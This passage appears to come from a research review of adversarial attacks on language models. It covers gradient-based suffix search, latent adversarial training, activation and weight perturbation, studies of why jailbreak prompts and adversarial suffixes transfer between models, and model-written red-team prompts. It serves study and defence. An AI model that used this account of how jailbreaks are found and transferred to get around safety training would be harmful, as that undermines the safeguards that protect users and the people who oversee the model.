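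Fluency mattered less than Thompson and colleagues had assumed, since an ungrammatical text can still make its subject obvious. Cardoso and colleagues had three people, including one of the authors, rate how clearly each text showed the feature's pattern. Adding a fluency penalty to GCG made no significant difference to the ratings, but texts with higher activation tended to be rated higher (correlation 0.65).

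The raters had already seen an explanation of each feature and ordinary text that activated it, so they only had to judge whether the optimised text matched a known pattern. This is easier than working out an unknown one. A stricter test would show people only the optimised text and ask them to predict which new passages activate the feature. *ContextBench* (2025), a benchmark for editing text so that it activates chosen features, treats fluency as part of the task, which makes more sense for producing realistic test inputs than for explaining features.

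### Perturbing activations and weights

The obstacle of discrete tokens disappears inside the model, where activations are continuous and PGD works again. Latent adversarial training uses this to make a model robust without searching for any text. Let f be the model's early layers and g the rest. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), which uses the method as a comparison, gives the objective as

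minimise over θ: max over δ of [ L( g(f(x) + δ), y ) − L( g(f(x) + δ), ỹ ) ],

where y is the answer the developers want, ỹ is one they don't want, and δ has a limited L2 length. The attacker changes the activations to make ỹ more likely than y, and training adjusts the weights θ to undo this.

Latent adversarial training is appealing because its perturbations can expose a weakness without an example of the input that triggers it, as *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) explains. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) evaluated the method on trojans and on attacks that were new to the model. The idea predates chat models, since *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) cites 2019 work on the hidden layers of adversarially trained networks. More recently,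 *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) runs PGD on the activations at four depths of a model to train it not to leak private information.

An attack on a model's activations gives an auditor weaker evidence of a flaw than an attack on its input text, because the search may find activations that cause bad output but that no input text could produce. Training against such activations wastes effort, and reporting them as a flaw overstates the risk.

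Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations. Adversarial attacks on activations also replace f(x) with f(x) + δ, but the available evidence suggests that steering arose separately. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* describes the perturbations used for steering as products of "probing or causal interventions", and adds that, as far as its authors knew, nobody had yet used them for latent adversarial training. A common way to find a steering direction is to subtract a model's average activations on one set of prompts from its average on another, which involves no attacker and no worst-case search. The paper's description is a single remark in a literature review, so it is limited evidence about the field's history.

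Researchers can also perturb a model's weights. In *Perturbation*, Rozner and Shain (2026) train a model for a few steps on one deliberately wrong example, such as "A glam quacks" in place of "A duck quacks", then measure where else "glam" becomes more likely. If the change spreads mostly to other sentences about the animal rather than to sentences about ducking, the model must represent the two senses of "duck" differently.

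In one test, Rozner and Shain checked whether the change separated the "-er" in "teacher" from the "-er" in "taller". A score of 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. RoBERTa-large scored 0.89, and the same network before training scored 0.52. The untrained network is an important control because some popular methods find structure even in untrained networks. Rozner and Shain call their example adversarial, but they choose it by hand and don't search for the worst case, so their work is only loosely related to robustness research.

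### Why attacks transfer between language models

Ilyas and colleagues attributed the transfer of adversarial examples between image classifiers to non-robust features that different networks learn from the same data. For language models, most of the evidence on transfer concerns jailbreaks, prompts that make a model answer requests its developers trained it to refuse.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 models, with ten responses to each. They used only harmless prompts to measure how similar two models were. For each harmless prompt, they found the 100 others that each model represented most similarly, then calculated how much these sets overlapped between models. When two models were very similar, a jailbreak prompt's success on one was always a good predictor of its success on the other.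 Transfer was also strong between some dissimilar models, so high similarity was sufficient for strong transfer in this sample but not necessary.

Researchers also increased the similarity between models' representations directly, by training one model to imitate another's answers to harmless requests. For one pair, this raised the overlap from 0.28 to 0.42, and more attacks then transferred. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but imitation also makes the models' answers more alike, so the experiment can't show which change caused the increase in transfer.

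Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, separate them in a simple mathematical model. Suppose two networks give the same output for every input, but the second network's internal numbers are a rotated version of the first's. Any attack on the input transfers perfectly, because the outputs are identical. An attack that adds δ to the activations does not, because the same δ points in a different direction relative to what the second network reads out. With a random rotation in H dimensions, the effect on the second network is on average about

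√( 2 / (πH) )

of the effect on the first, and it is as likely to help as to harm. For H = 4,096, that is about 1.2%.

Among ten CIFAR-10 classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights, perturbations of the image transferred from one model to another, but perturbations of later layers mostly didn't. Optimised embeddings that correspond to no real tokens rarely transferred between separately developed language models. They did transfer between 13 versions of one Llama model, whose activations pointed in nearly the same directions (average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with below 0.05 for separate models).

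These findings don't necessarily contradict Angell and colleagues' claim that similar representations explain transfer, because the two papers use different ideas of similarity. Rotating a model's activations doesn't change which prompts are neighbours, so Angell and colleagues would score the two networks in the mathematical example as identical. To transfer, attacks on text seem to need models that group inputs in similar ways, and attacks on activations also need the models to represent the same things with the same directions.

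Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, studied 10,000 suffixes for each of four models. Transfer depended mainly on how far a suffix moved the activations along the direction that separates requests the model treats as harmful from harmless ones. The similarity in meaning between the original request and the new one explained less than 5% of the variation in success. Suffixes also transferred better from one model to another than the reverse for one pair of models, which no symmetric measure of similarity can explain by itself.

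Other results show that shared origins don't guarantee transfer. *Snare* (2026) reports almost no transfer between models and versions of them that had received a little extra training. That training was a defence designed to interfere with suffix searches, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary updates. *SharedSAE* (2026) found features shared by four language models, but their effects on the models' output were related but not identical.

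The evidence supports shared representations better than shared non-robust features, largely because few researchers have tested the second idea in language models. *Unleashing the Unseen* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested whether suffixes contain features, and found some that produced a recognisable style of answer. People can see those patterns, so they aren't evidence for non-robust features, which are hidden. Both explanations could also be true, since models with similar representations would presumably share non-robust features too.

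A language version of the fixed-target experiment would be more informative. Researchers could add optimised tokens to film reviews to make a model misjudge them, train a new model on the altered reviews with the wrong answers as labels, and test it on ordinary reviews.

### Gradient search and model-written prompts

Auditors can also use one language model to write test prompts for another, as Perez and colleagues did in 2022 when they trained a model to write prompts that led to toxic answers. Jones and colleagues agree that such prompts are more natural, but argue that their own search takes less computation and can look for rare behaviours more directly.

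A later comparison suggests that model-written prompts are more practical for testing behaviour. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) describes a method in which one model writes and revises prompts for another. It took an average of 34 seconds and about $0.03 to find a successful prompt, while GCG was usually slower and needed specialised hardware. Robey helped to develop this method, but its practical advantage is clear, because it needs only the other model's answers. Gradient searches such as GCG need the model's weights, which outside auditors of commercial models rarely have.

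This comparison doesn't show how AI companies and government institutes divide their testing between the two methods. Model-written prompts probably suit most audits of behaviour, because an auditor can usually describe the behaviour in words.

Gradient search keeps an advantage when nobody can describe the target. A language model prompted to write text that activates feature 2,738 has nothing to guide it, whereas a gradient can at least point to a replacement token. Cardoso and colleagues also rule out repeated calls to a large language model as too expensive when every feature needs its own search. *ContextBench* includes a mixed method that periodically prompts a language model for new versions of the text and then continues the gradient search from those.

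### From an elicited output to a likely one

For a language model, the probability that a user sees an output o is

P(o) = Σ P(x) · p(o | x), summed over all prompts x.

A search looks for one prompt x with a high p(o | x), the probability that the model produces output o given that prompt, and usually ignores P(x), the probability that anyone writes the prompt. Few possible texts resemble anything a person would type. An output that requires one particular string of gibberish will almost never occur by accident, though it may still matter if someone deliberately looks for it.

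Even p(o | x) may be low after a successful search. Jones and colleagues count a search as successful if each token of o is the model's most likely next token. If o has three tokens, each with a 20% chance and every alternative less likely, the search succeeds, but a model that samples tokens according to their probabilities would produce o only 0.8% of the time.

For this reason, Angell and colleagues score ten responses to each prompt from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully harmful) and report both the average and the maximum. The average estimates how harmful the responses usually are, and the maximum shows how harmful they can be. A prompt that produces one fully harmful response and nine refusals has an average of 0.1 and a maximum of 1. Ten responses are too few to rule out rare outputs, since a response that occurs 1% of the time would be missing from ten samples about 90% of the time.

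The prompts may still point to a wider problem. Jones and colleagues gave GPT-3 a hundred short prompts that had made GPT-2 produce toxic text, and about 20% made GPT-3 do the same. A failure that occurs in both models is less likely to be a quirk of one set of weights. Testing ordinary rewordings of a prompt would show more directly whether the failure extends to things people might write.

A search that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model is safe. Jones and colleagues note that their method doesn't certify the absence of a failure. Thompson and colleagues ran 60 searches for text that activated the "example" neuron, varying only the random starting point, and found maximum activations from 2.4 to 10.2. An auditor who had run only the least successful search could have wrongly concluded that the neuron never responds strongly.
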